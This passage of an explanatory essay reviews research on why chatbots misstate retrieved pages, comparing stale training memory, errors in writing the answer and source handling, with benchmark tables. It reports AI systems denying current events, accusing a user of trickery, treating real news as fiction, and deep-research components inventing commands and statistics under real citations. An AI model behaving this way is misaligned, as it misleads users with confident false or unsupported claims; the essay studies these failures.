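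They also describe models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the rates for current assistants. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes conflicts within a model's memory from conflicts between memory and the page. It measures the first by how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, and the second by how far a contradictory text shifts those answers. Facts that change over time should produce both kinds of conflict, because training texts from different years contradict each other. If the Alder Museum had changed its prices every year, the model's memory of any one price might be weak, whereas training texts would be much more consistent about a president who stayed in office for a decade.

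### What a wrong date does to the odds

How much weight a page should get against memory depends on the time since the training cutoff. Suppose a political office changes hands about once in ten years. One year after the cutoff, there is about a one in ten chance that the remembered office-holder has left, so the odds are 9 to 1 that they are still in office. Suppose a page then names a successor. Some pages are satirical, fictional or wrong, so assume that such a page is 50 times more likely to appear if the successor is in office than if not.

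Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds for the successor by 50:

1 to 9 becomes 50 to 9, and 50 ÷ (50 + 9) ≈ 85%

The result is very different for someone who thinks that almost no time has passed. The chance that the office changed hands in the last four days is only about one in a thousand, which gives odds of 999 to 1 for the old office-holder. With the same page:

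1 to 999 becomes 50 to 999, and 50 ÷ (50 + 999) ≈ 5%

Dismissing the page then follows logically from a wrong date. Even if a language model doesn't carry out this calculation, the example shows that a model could reject a good page without any general tendency to distrust pages.

A second, independent page would raise the 5% to about 71%, and a third would bring it close to 100%. But extra pages don't help if the model treats the whole conversation as an invented scenario, because they could all be part of the same invention.

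Telling a model today's date may not stop it from writing as if it were an earlier year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested models by asking them for the current year and by having them continue phrases such as "In 2025 there" to see whether the next verb was in the past tense. When the system prompt gave a different year, the models stated that year in 94.6% of trials, but their verb tenses shifted to match it in only 1.7%. A model could therefore repeat the right date and still write about last year as the future, as Bing's chatbot did with the Avatar sequel. The study used short artificial phrases and open models, most of them small, so it does not show that the same thing happens when a large assistant reads a news page.

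### Assistants that denied the present

Since 2025, users have documented several cases of newer assistants rejecting current dates or events. These cases matter for the memory explanation only if the assistant had a current page in its context, so readers need to know whether search was on.

A post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, describes an exchange from April 2025. While helping with a script, the model called some 2025 dates "far in the future" and attributed them to the user's system clock. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now". It is unclear whether search was on.

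The best-known case involves Gemini 3, which Google released on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it the day before and told it that the year was 2025. The model repeatedly rejected this and accused him of trickery. dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that its training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. One search ended the dispute, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. In this case, the model's training data outweighed what a user told it, but not what it found by searching.

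*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post by a writer of non-fiction about recent AI news, also discusses Gemini 3. The writer asked the model to edit a text, and the summary of its reasoning called the text "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It is again unclear whether search was on, but the user had put the current information in the context. In the odds calculation, additional pages would be useless if the model read them this way. The model still edited the text, so the episode does not show that it would have given a wrong answer about the events.

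In the fourth case, the magazine WIRED tested chatbots on breaking news. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, it asked about the capture using the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the search assistant Perplexity. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes WIRED's account of the test. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture, while Claude and Gemini answered correctly, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

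Search was probably off when ChatGPT gave its denial. When the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference must have been whether the system searched. The comparison is imperfect because far more had been written about the event by then, and an earlier search might have found less.

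Perplexity's denial is harder to classify. The company told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, and according to CJR, the system therefore spent less computation on the answer. The reply said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", so the model may have had fairly recent text, either from a search or from training.

The Karpathy exchange and ChatGPT's denial are therefore outdated answers rather than misreports of a source. They show how strongly remembered training data can influence a model's answers when only a user contradicts it. Memory may also have contributed to the decision not to search, if the system classified the question as one the model could answer without searching. But CJR points out that companies do not disclose how their systems make that decision, and signals unrelated to memory could have determined it.

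### Is it wrong to resist a page?

Many of these experiments reward a model for repeating something false. Xie and colleagues, for example, used a paragraph that names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, but a model that still answered "Paris" would serve a user better. In 2024, Google's AI summaries advised people to put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned a joke or an unreliable page. A little more resistance to the retrieved text would have helped. On this objection, a high memorization ratio may mean that a model is sensibly rejecting false text.

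A model has only its memory and its context to go on, so a false page and a page reporting a recent change can look the same, since both contradict what the model learned. Wu and colleagues found that making models more resistant to false pages also made them more likely to reject correct ones. Their method compared the probabilities of the model's answers with and without the page, adjusted for the fact that answers with a page tend to get higher probabilities, and kept the remembered answer if it scored higher. GPT-4o then adopted false pages about two thirds less often, but its rate of wrongly keeping a remembered answer over a correct page quadrupled. For Llama 3, that rate rose about ninefold.

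Still, the trade-off is worse for some models than others. When Claude Opus had a correct memory and was shown a false page, it kept the memory 59% of the time. When its memory was wrong and the page was correct, it kept the memory only 4% of the time. The design of the test probably helped, because many of the false pages were absurd and many of the wrong memories were weak. Neither clue would help the model judge a report of a surprising event such as Maduro's capture, so it would have to rely on the date, the reputation of the source, and the number of independent pages that agree.

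A model may also disbelieve a page for reasons other than outdated facts. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether Gemini's behaviour is a side effect of training it to resist *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a text to take control of a model. This is only a guess, but it would change the odds calculation. If the model treated a page as 5 times likelier under the successor instead of 50, the successor's probability would be only 36%, even with the right date and starting odds of 9 to 1 against the successor. A denial therefore does not show whether the model had the wrong date or gave the page too little weight.

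When a page conflicts with what a chatbot learned in training, the chatbot can report what the page says and mention the conflict. Such an answer would not misreport the page, whether the page was false or just newer than the model.

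## The view that the error is made in writing the answer

A model can misstate the right page even when the page is in its context and nothing it learned in training contradicts it. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, most of Llama 3's errors with a correct page matched neither the page nor the answer the model gave from memory. According to the writing explanation, such errors arise while the model turns the retrieved text into new sentences.

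If this explanation is right, better search engines and later training cutoffs would not be enough to stop misreporting. Researchers often use the term *hallucination* for content that a source does not support, whether it contradicts the source or only goes beyond it.

### How a correct source becomes a wrong claim

In the simplest error, the model puts a correct number under the wrong label, as Bing's chatbot did when it gave Gap's unadjusted gross margin as the adjusted one. Another common error is dropping a qualifier. Suppose the Alder Museum announces that it has proposed a £14 ticket for next year, and a chatbot answers that the museum has approved it. Words such as "proposed", "up to" and "in mice" are easy to leave out because the sentence still reads well without them.

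*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples of other errors from *deep research* systems, which split a question among several components, most of them run by language models, and produce a long report with citations. A component of one such system, Nvidia's AI-Q, merged two sources into one claim. It wrote that the US branch of the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, or roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The press release it cited gives the $1 billion but not the percentage, which came from other documents.

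The merged sentence also makes little sense, because if $1 billion were 0.5% of a year's income, that income would be $200 billion, far more than any accounting firm earns. If the percentage refers to one year's share of the investment, the income would be about $67 billion, which is more plausible. A qualifier such as "per year" may be missing from AI-Q's sentence or from one of its source documents.

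A model can also claim more than a study supports. AI-Q wrote that a Japanese study had found consumers willing to pay for food safety measures, and that this supported "a plausible channel" for higher spending per unit of food. What people say they would pay is weak evidence of what they will buy. Hirsch and colleagues found that two parts of the sentence had no support in the notes the component had received. But some of those points appear on the page it cited, so the model may have learned them in training, in which case memory contributed to the error.

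The last kind of error is an invented detail that completes a pattern. AI-Q gave complete commands for making Google's Kubernetes Engine, a service that runs software on groups of computers, add and remove machines on a schedule. The commands included an option called "enable-scheduled-autoscaling", and AI-Q cited Google's manual for them. The manual does not contain the options, although they look genuine. A later component shortened the passage to a general statement that the service supports schedules, which removed the invented commands but kept the false claim in a form that is harder to check.

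### Why generating text could produce these errors

Two similar candidates for the next word are enough to cause some of these errors. When a model has written "adjusted gross margin of", both percentages in Gap's sentence are plausible continuations, and attention heads can copy either. If the right one has a probability of 90%, a model that samples in proportion to probability will write the wrong one in a tenth of its answers.

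A model can also produce a word that is in neither source. It scores each candidate word by comparing a list of numbers that represents the text so far with a list that represents the word. These lists partly encode meaning, so "king" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen" plus "man". Because of how the comparison works, the scores follow the same pattern:

score(king) + score(woman) ≈ score(queen) + score(man)

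If the text makes both "king" and "woman" likely next words, the model must also score "queen" or "man" about as high as the less likely of the two, even if the text mentions neither. Chang and McCallum describe this limit in a paper cited by *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of causes and remedies. It is unclear how much this limit affects today's large models.

Once a model writes a wrong word, it continues from that word. During basic training, a model predicts the next word of other people's text, so the preceding words are usually correct, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, and *Hallucinations in LLMs* cites work by Wang and Sennrich that connects it with invented content in machine translation. Exposure bias could explain why an answer that has wrongly begun "adjusted for" goes on to name a type of cost,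 because the sentence needs one.

Training may also teach a model to add details. XSum, a dataset for training summarisers, uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article lacks, so a model trained on XSum learns to add facts that aren't in the text it is summarising. In 2020 Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in over 70% of models' one-sentence summaries on XSum, according to *HALT-RAG* (2025), a paper on detecting such content. Those models are obsolete, but developers still train assistants on sample answers and on ratings of their answers. If raters prefer full and fluent answers and don't check every detail against the source, the model learns to fill gaps with details the source doesn't support.

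All of these mechanisms are plausible, but we can only guess whether any of them caused a particular error in a current assistant. The invented Google commands could come from exposure bias, from training on detailed manuals, or from the regular patterns that real command options follow. The model learned those patterns in training, so the writing explanation still involves memory in a broad sense, but memory of how texts are usually written rather than of a fact that conflicts with the source.

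### Error rates with a supplied document

Several benchmarks measure how often models misstate a document that the tester has put in the context. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and elsewhere, describes one called FACTS Grounding. People wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as finance, medicine and law, with instructions to use only the document. The requests called for long answers but not for expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning.

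Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 then judged every answer, including their own. An answer failed if it contained even one unsupported claim or was too vague, such as one that explained a fall in revenue only by saying that the company had faced challenges. The score is the share of answers that passed, averaged over the two judges. The table compares it with the share of questions that the same models answered correctly from memory in a separate test.

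| | With a supplied document | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 43% |
| o3 | 36% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 21% |

Across the 15 models tested, the models that remembered the most did not tend to do worst when given a document. They should have if remembered facts caused most of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash remembered little but did well with documents, o3 remembered a lot but did poorly with them, and o4-mini did poorly at both. This is only weak evidence against the memory explanation, because stronger models may be better at both tasks for unrelated reasons.

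A score of 70% does not mean that 30% of the claims were wrong. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, and each has an independent 98% chance of matching the document. The chance that all 20 do is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

So a model that misstates one claim in fifty could fail a third of the time.

The judges also seem too strict. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 answers, and the counts here are reconstructed from the published accuracy figures. The human raters accepted about 252 answers and rejected 68. GPT-5 rejected 115, but the humans had rejected only 46 of those. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 75 but missed 35 of the 68 that the humans rejected. On average, the two judges accepted 70% of the answers, compared with 79% for the humans. The scores in the table may therefore be several points too low, though the judges' errors could affect some models more than others.

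Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, uses a simpler task. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles to summarise and tells it to use only the article and draw no inferences. The company's detector counts a summary as a hallucination if it scores below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusals don't count. When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%.

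The error rates Vectara measured were higher for longer articles and for complex ones. One of its complex examples is a passage from a manual on how a chip's pin settings control its startup. A model is unlikely to have a firm memory of those settings that conflicts with the manual, so the writing explanation fits errors on such texts better than the memory explanation does. It is less clear why some of the most capable models did worse than a small one. They may draw more inferences, which break Vectara's rules even when they are sensible.

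Automatic detectors make mistakes too. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven methods on 6,461 texts in which people had marked the unsupported words. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged words that people had also marked with the share of marked words that the method flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. The best method scored 0.52 for words and 0.69 for whole sentences. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's own researchers, acknowledges that trained detectors and language models used as judges both still have difficulty with the task. The published rates are therefore better for showing that the problem exists than for ranking models whose rates differ by a few points.

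The human markings are more direct evidence, although they cover older models. In one collection that Huang and Lane used, summaries averaged 124 words, and people marked 3% of the words as unsupported. In another, which had summaries by ten models, people marked 15%. Huang and Lane suggest that differences in the marking instructions and the models help explain such gaps.

*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026), an analysis on the commercial site AIMultiple, tests only whether newer models invent evidence. It gives them very long texts and asks 204 questions about figures that the target document does not contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence in 98% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 97% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81%. Claude Fable 5 managed 100%, but it ran as an agent that could work in several steps, so its result isn't directly comparable. Current models can evidently avoid inventing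 an answer most of the time when the text doesn't contain one. The test does not measure how often they confuse two figures that are both in the text.

### More searching and less accurate reports

A deep research report draws on many documents at once, which gives the model more chances to confuse them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports answering 130 research questions. A program split each report into claims and paired them with their citations. The researchers then checked whether each link worked and fetched the cited pages. Language models judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it, or left the matter uncertain.

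For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the models' claims much less often. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate, at 77%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 49%, GPT-5.4 at 48% and GPT-5 Mini at 39%. A reader who only clicks the links and glances at the pages would miss most of the unsupported claims.

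Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported at each limit.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

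The shares of links that worked and pages that were relevant stayed above 92% throughout. The paper's summary gives the average loss of accuracy as about 42%, but this is the mean of two drops measured in percentage points, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average of two such different results is a poor guide to how a third model would do.

Each model had the same parametric memory at every search limit, so its memory alone cannot explain the decline. Onweller and colleagues suggest the cause is "attention dilution", in which a model that draws on more passages becomes more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. This explanation fits the way attention heads copy text from different places in the context, but the experiment did not measure attention, so it remains a hypothesis.

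The comparison has other weaknesses. A model that searches more can write a different report with more claims, including harder ones and more facts from memory, so its accuracy on the same claims may not have changed. The starting rates may also rest on few claims. GPT-5.4's 79%, for example, could be 11 correct claims out of 14. And when several uncited sentences came before a citation, the program assumed that the citation covered all of them, so some may have failed even though the citation did not apply to them.

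### Tracing a mistake to the component that made it

Hirsch and colleagues used a design that can separate some of these causes. They recorded the inputs and outputs of each component in three open-source deep research systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They then judged each component's sentences against its own inputs rather than the original web pages. The components have similar roles in all three systems. *Searchers* extract or summarise what a search returns, *researchers* write notes from that material, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a *reporter* that drafts the chapters.

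The judge, GPT-5 mini, first looked for passages in the component's input that supported the sentence. If they did not fully support it, the sentence counted as a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge checked whether the sentence kept any citations those passages contained. A sentence that matched its input could therefore still count as a mistake if it left out a citation. On 50 sentences that people also classified, the method gave the same label 76% of the time.

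The main test covered 20 research questions and, for most components, up to ten sentences per question. The table's last column is the product of the first two and gives the share of all tested sentences that the component's input did not support.

| | Sentences with a mistake | Share of mistakes that were hallucinations | Sentences with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q researcher | 71% | 79% | 56% |
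| AI-Q orchestrator | 31% | 31% | 10% |
| MS-Agent researcher | 47% | 92% | 43% |
| MS-Agent reporter | 62% | 78% | 48% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | 17% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are strong evidence for the writing explanation because the judge had the same text as the component, so a page that the search missed could not cause a sentence to fail. Components that handled one document at a time did much better. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages contained mistakes in 0.9% of sentences and TrajectoryKit's in 15%, compared with 62% for AI-Q's search summaries, which combined several pages.

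The components also used different models, so these results don't show that combining sources causes the errors. AI-Q's researcher ran on Nemotron Nano 30B, a small model from Nvidia, while its orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2. MS-Agent used GPT-5 mini for its researcher and reporter, and GPT-5 for its orchestrator. TrajectoryKit used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout, and hallucinations made up most of the mistakes at every stage. Hirsch and colleagues therefore think that the model's strength matters more than its role in the system. They note that a proper test would run the same system with the same model in every role.

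They also traced errors in the final reports to their origin. In AI-Q, 85% began with the orchestrator, even though it made mistakes less than half as often as the researcher. One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. The method also checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, only the orchestrator's mistake is counted. The method may therefore undercount false claims that began earlier.

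Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports and 11% in MS-Agent's. Most of the rest were citation problems, as in the PwC example, where the percentage was in the component's input but not on the page it cited. Someone who opened that page would reasonably conclude that the model had made the number up. *Cited but Not Verified* compares claims only with their cited pages, so the failures it counts probably include many such cases. In TrajectoryKit's reports, by contrast, hallucinations made up 95% of the errors, and the system's orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source.

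In a further test on 50 questions, Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes that AI-Q's researcher passed to the orchestrator with extracts from the pages. The share of claims with a supporting citation rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. This fits the view that the error is made in writing the answer, since the change removed a round of rewriting. But each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the gain could be due to chance.

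### When missing text looks like a writing error

An incomplete page can produce the same wrong answer as careless writing. If a tool cuts off the museum's ticket page before the current price, the chatbot may answer with the £8 at the top. Someone who compares the answer with the full page will think the model misread it. Deep research systems do cut pages this way. MS-Agent's searcher received at most 50,000 characters of a page, and TrajectoryKit's at most 200,000.

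This objection weakens the evidence from Onweller and colleagues considerably. They fetched the pages again for judging, so the judge may have had more text than the model did, or a newer version. The judge could also have had less text, since it received only 5,000 characters of each page when it assessed relevance. If the same limit applied to the check for support, it would have failed some claims whose evidence came later on the page.

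The objection is much weaker against FACTS Grounding and Vectara's test, in which the model receives the document without having to search for it. Hirsch and colleagues also avoid most of the problem by taking each component's input from the system's own log, so if a page arrived incomplete, the judge had the same incomplete text. A component that filled the gap with an invented figure would still fail, and should, because it could have left the figure out.

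In a system with several components, though, an error that one component makes in writing becomes part of the source text for the next. For one question, AI-Q's search service summarised articles about a new US Space Force office that coordinates work in the region between the Earth and the Moon. It added that the office would share tracking data with NASA and others, which none of the articles mentioned. The researcher repeated the claim, and the orchestrator put a version of it in the final report with links to real articles. The researcher and the orchestrator had both accurately reported the text they were given. The writing explanation therefore describes the search service's error, while the source-handling explanation describes the orchestrator's.

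Memory is harder to exclude, because a model that adds a true fact from its training to a summary fails these benchmarks just as it would for an invented one. Annotators of one of the collections in *SHAM-Bench* had a separate label, "benign", for additions that the passage did not support but that a reader would accept, such as common knowledge. Neither FACTS Grounding nor Vectara's test reports such additions separately, so some of the failures they count may be facts that the model remembered correctly.

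## What happens when the right page is put in front of the model

Supplying the right page is the most direct test of the three explanations. As in the imagined test with two museums, the errors should stop if source handling caused them. If memory caused them, they should continue only for facts the model learned in training, and if the writing caused them, they should continue for all facts.

The earlier conflict experiments mostly used altered passages. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, used real changes instead.

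### Facts that changed after training

The test set contains 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported by any developer of the tested models. The facts concern US drug labels (62), company revenues and stock listings (52), athletes' clubs (47), deaths (43), senior executives (13) and chemicals that may cause cancer (8). Each has an outdated value and a current one, which makes a stale answer easy to recognise.

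The first part of the study tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with OpenAI's web search. One prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether the sentence "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. The sentence was false, because Enrique Lores had become chief executive on 1 March. Luna searched PayPal's site for "Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership", received 18 results and opened none of them. It then confirmed the claim and cited an article on the site.

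Luna had probably learned Chriss's name in training, but the name was also in the user's question and in Luna's own query, which would tend to bring up pages about him. The cited article was out of date. Luna could therefore have taken the answer from the wrong source without relying on memory.

In the second part, Luna and six configurations of open models (models that anyone can download and run) received the same search results. For each fact, the researchers stored ten results from the search engine Brave, with titles, addresses and snippets, and every search returned that list, whatever the query. They added the page with the current value to the 62 of 223 lists that lacked it. A bad query or poor ranking could therefore not keep the right page out of the results, and the main source-handling failure left was that a model chose not to open it.

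The table shows how often each model answered without opening a page. Accuracy excludes replies in which the model declined to answer, and the last column counts citations to pages that contradict the answer.

| | Answered without opening a page | Accuracy on open questions | Answers with a contradicting citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, OpenAI's search | 53.6% | 93.5% | 2.6% |
| Luna, stored results | 9.9% | 91.8% | 1.0% |
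| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 94.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 92.4% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 95.4% | 3.7% |
| gemma-4-31b | 64.6% | 92.0% | 4.9% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 56.5% | 89.6% | 6.4% |
| qwen3-8b | 76.0% | 85.8% | 9.4% |

Luna opened pages far more often with the researchers' search tool than with OpenAI's, so how much it relies on snippets depends on the tool. Its accuracy on open questions was about the same with both tools, but fewer of its citations contradicted its answers when it used the researchers' tool.

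Most answers were correct, but ordinary conversations may produce more errors than these prompts did, because most of the prompts required a verdict in a fixed final line. In a separate check without search, that requirement lowered Luna's rate of accepting false claims by 17.5 percentage points.

### Stale answers from snippets

Walters and colleagues then counted the stale answers according to what the model had opened, for all seven configurations with stored results.

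| | Answers | Stale answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets alone | 1,366 | 87 | 6.4% |
| Page opened but not cited | 990 | 17 | 1.7% |
| Opened page cited | 632 | 8 | 1.3% |

Snippets alone account for 87 of the 112 stale answers, or 78%, but for only 46% of all answers.

Part of this gap may come from differences between the models. qwen3-8b relied on snippets most and was the least accurate. Suppose a weak model gives stale answers 8% of the time and a strong one 1%, whether or not they open the page. Each gives 1,000 answers, and the weak model writes 800 of them from snippets while the strong one writes 100. Then 65 of the 900 snippet answers (7%) would be stale, compared with 25 of the other 1,100 (2%).

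Comparing the rates within each model would settle this, but the study gives them only for all models together. The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. If each configuration made errors on open questions at its own rate regardless of what it read, the mix of models would make about 10% of snippet answers and 7% of the rest wrong, a ratio of 1.4. The stale rates differ by a factor of about four. The estimate counts all wrong answers, not just stale ones, and assumes that every configuration contributed equally. Even so, differences between models probably explain only part of the gap.

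The subject of the question matters too. When the open models answered questions about athletes' clubs from snippets alone, 53 of 262 answers (20%) were stale, compared with 1 of 48 when they cited a page they had opened. More than half of the stale snippet answers were about sport.

In 34 of the 47 sports lists, at least one snippet gave the player's current club, and in 33 at least one gave the old club, so at least 20 lists contained both. In those lists, a model that read only the snippets had to choose between two clubs with little text to show which was newer. Its memory could lead it to choose the old club, as seemed to happen with GPT-4 when Xie and colleagues gave it passages supporting both sides. The first line of a player's Wikipedia page usually names the current club.

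For drug labels, by contrast, only 5 of the 62 lists had the current wording in a snippet, so a model that opened no pages usually lacked the information.

The citations suggest that the models often had access to the right page. When the researchers asked open questions and requested sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers led to pages that contradicted those answers, compared with 6 of the 694 citations attached to current answers.

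Some questions also led to stale answers in both settings. Prompts that Luna had answered with stale information using OpenAI's search produced another stale answer with the stored results in 12 of 93 cases, compared with 61 of 1,215 for prompts Luna had passed. Misleading search results could explain this, but so could outdated facts that many models learned from similar training text.

### The page in the prompt

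In a further test, Walters and colleagues put the page into the prompt themselves. They used 50 claims about footballers and basketball players who had changed clubs in 2026. Each claim gave the player's former club as the current one, so the correct verdict was always "inaccurate". The table shows how often three models accepted the outdated claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

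| | No evidence | Search results to choose from | Wikipedia page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

The Gemma results are the best evidence for the source-handling explanation. The model accepted half of the outdated claims when the prompt contained no evidence, so it had probably learned many of the old clubs. It accepted none when the prompt included the page. With only fifty cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, but the model clearly did not often follow its memory over the page.

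Gemma never opened a page in the test with search results, so its successes as well as the 14 failures that Walters and colleagues point to came without one. Only the comparison with the test that put the page in the prompt is informative about whether having the page helps.

The qwen results fit neither the memory nor the source-handling explanation well. With no evidence, qwen accepted only one outdated claim, but it should have accepted the most in that condition if memory were the main cause. It may still have remembered the old clubs and rejected or declined to verify nearly every claim. With the full page, it accepted eight outdated claims, and 12 of 49 when the prompt also asked for sources. The full page should have ended these errors if too little text were the main cause. A player's page also names former clubs, so qwen may have found the old name there and treated it as confirmation.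 The writing explanation predicts this kind of error, in which the model misreads the right text.

The test also removes the other search results from the prompt, and many of their snippets named the old club. The improvement could come from adding the right text or from removing the wrong text. Adding the page while keeping the other search results would separate these two effects.

The task was also easy, since the answer was usually in the first line. The researchers did not repeat the test with drug labels, where a change can appear deep in a long section of medical text.

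### Opened pages and forgotten questions

Even models that open pages can overlook what is in them. In another task, the researchers gave each model a sheet of four statements about a drug or a person, one of them outdated, and asked whether the sheet was accurate. gpt-oss-120b, which opened a page in 97% of its searches overall, missed the outdated statement in 23 of 132 cases (17%). When asked only to find sources for the statements, it did not flag the outdated one in 29 of 44 cases (66%). It may sometimes have opened the wrong page, but the large difference suggests that the instruction also mattered.

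Walters and colleagues suspected that the models lost track of the question, which comes before all the retrieved text. They re-ran 157 failed checks and repeated the full prompt after each page the model opened, without changing the search results or the pages. This corrected 41 of them (26%). The correction rate ranged from 1 of 22 for gemma without reasoning to 4 of 7 for gemma with reasoning.

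Missing text probably didn't cause those 41 errors, since the same pages were available both times. But the re-run included only failed checks, and simply repeating them might have corrected some by chance. The researchers reduced this risk by using the least random setting wherever a provider allowed it.

### Reading the scores inside the model

To see how the old and new answers compete, Walters and colleagues measured the scores of both clubs at each layer of three open models. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into scores for possible next words, as if that layer were the last. A second method, the *Jacobian lens*, converts the numbers differently.

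For the footballer Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona, the prompt began "Here is what you know about Anthony Gordon". It then listed his old club and three true facts, and asked which club he plays for. One version also included his current Wikipedia page. Both versions ended with "Anthony Gordon plays for", and the researchers read the scores at that point. They calculated two changes:

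change for the new club = its score with the page − its score without the page

change for the old club = its score with the page − its score without the page

In one of the upper layers of qwen3-8b, the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, and the model answered "Barcelona". On the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered "Newcastle".

The table shows the average changes over the upper third of the layers, measured with the logit lens. It separates cases where the model gave the new club from cases where it kept the old one. The scales differ between models, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

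| | New club, model updated | New club, model kept old answer | Old club, model updated | Old club, model kept old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | +19.0 | +5.7 | −21.2 | −0.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +2.3 | +0.9 | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| qwen3-8b | +9.5 | +3.4 | −7.4 | −2.4 |

Even when a model still answered with the old club, the page had raised the new club's score, so the model had not ignored it. In those cases, the new club typically led in the upper layers of qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b until the old club overtook it in the last few layers. In gemma, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

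Walters and colleagues conclude that the models promote the new answer but don't suppress the old one enough. The gemma figures show this clearly, but they include only nine failures. In the other two models, the page had less effect overall, with promotion and suppression both shrinking to between a third and two fifths of their usual size. The logit lens therefore gives no evidence that suppression was the particular problem in those two models. The Jacobian lens supports the conclusion better, because it shows a larger loss in suppression than in promotion for all three models.

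The prompt named the old club, so the club's late comeback doesn't necessarily support the memory explanation. A model could copy "Newcastle" from the list without any help from training. The wording of the prompt seems to have had a strong effect. With the page in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b kept the old club in 34 of these 57 cases but accepted only 1 of 50 outdated claims in the earlier test. The two sets of cases were different, but both involved recent transfers and Wikipedia pages. The earlier prompt presented the old club as a claim to check, while this one presented it as something the model already knew.

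The readings also do not identify a cause, because they show two scores moving but not which parts of the model moved them or whether changing those parts would change the answer. Ortu and colleagues could make a causal claim about GPT-2 because the answers changed when they altered the attention heads. Walters and colleagues leave such interventions to future work.

### Errors without an outdated memory

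A competing statement in the context can cause errors even when the model remembers the right answer. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 959 multiple-choice questions and six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The researchers wrote a correct statement, a true statement about a different year, and a false statement that gave the other year's value for 2015. Other questions varied the place instead of the year, or used different people or things with the same name.

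When the context contained only the correct statement, the models answered 98.7% of all questions correctly. For the questions each model could already answer without context, the table shows how often it then chose the wrong value.

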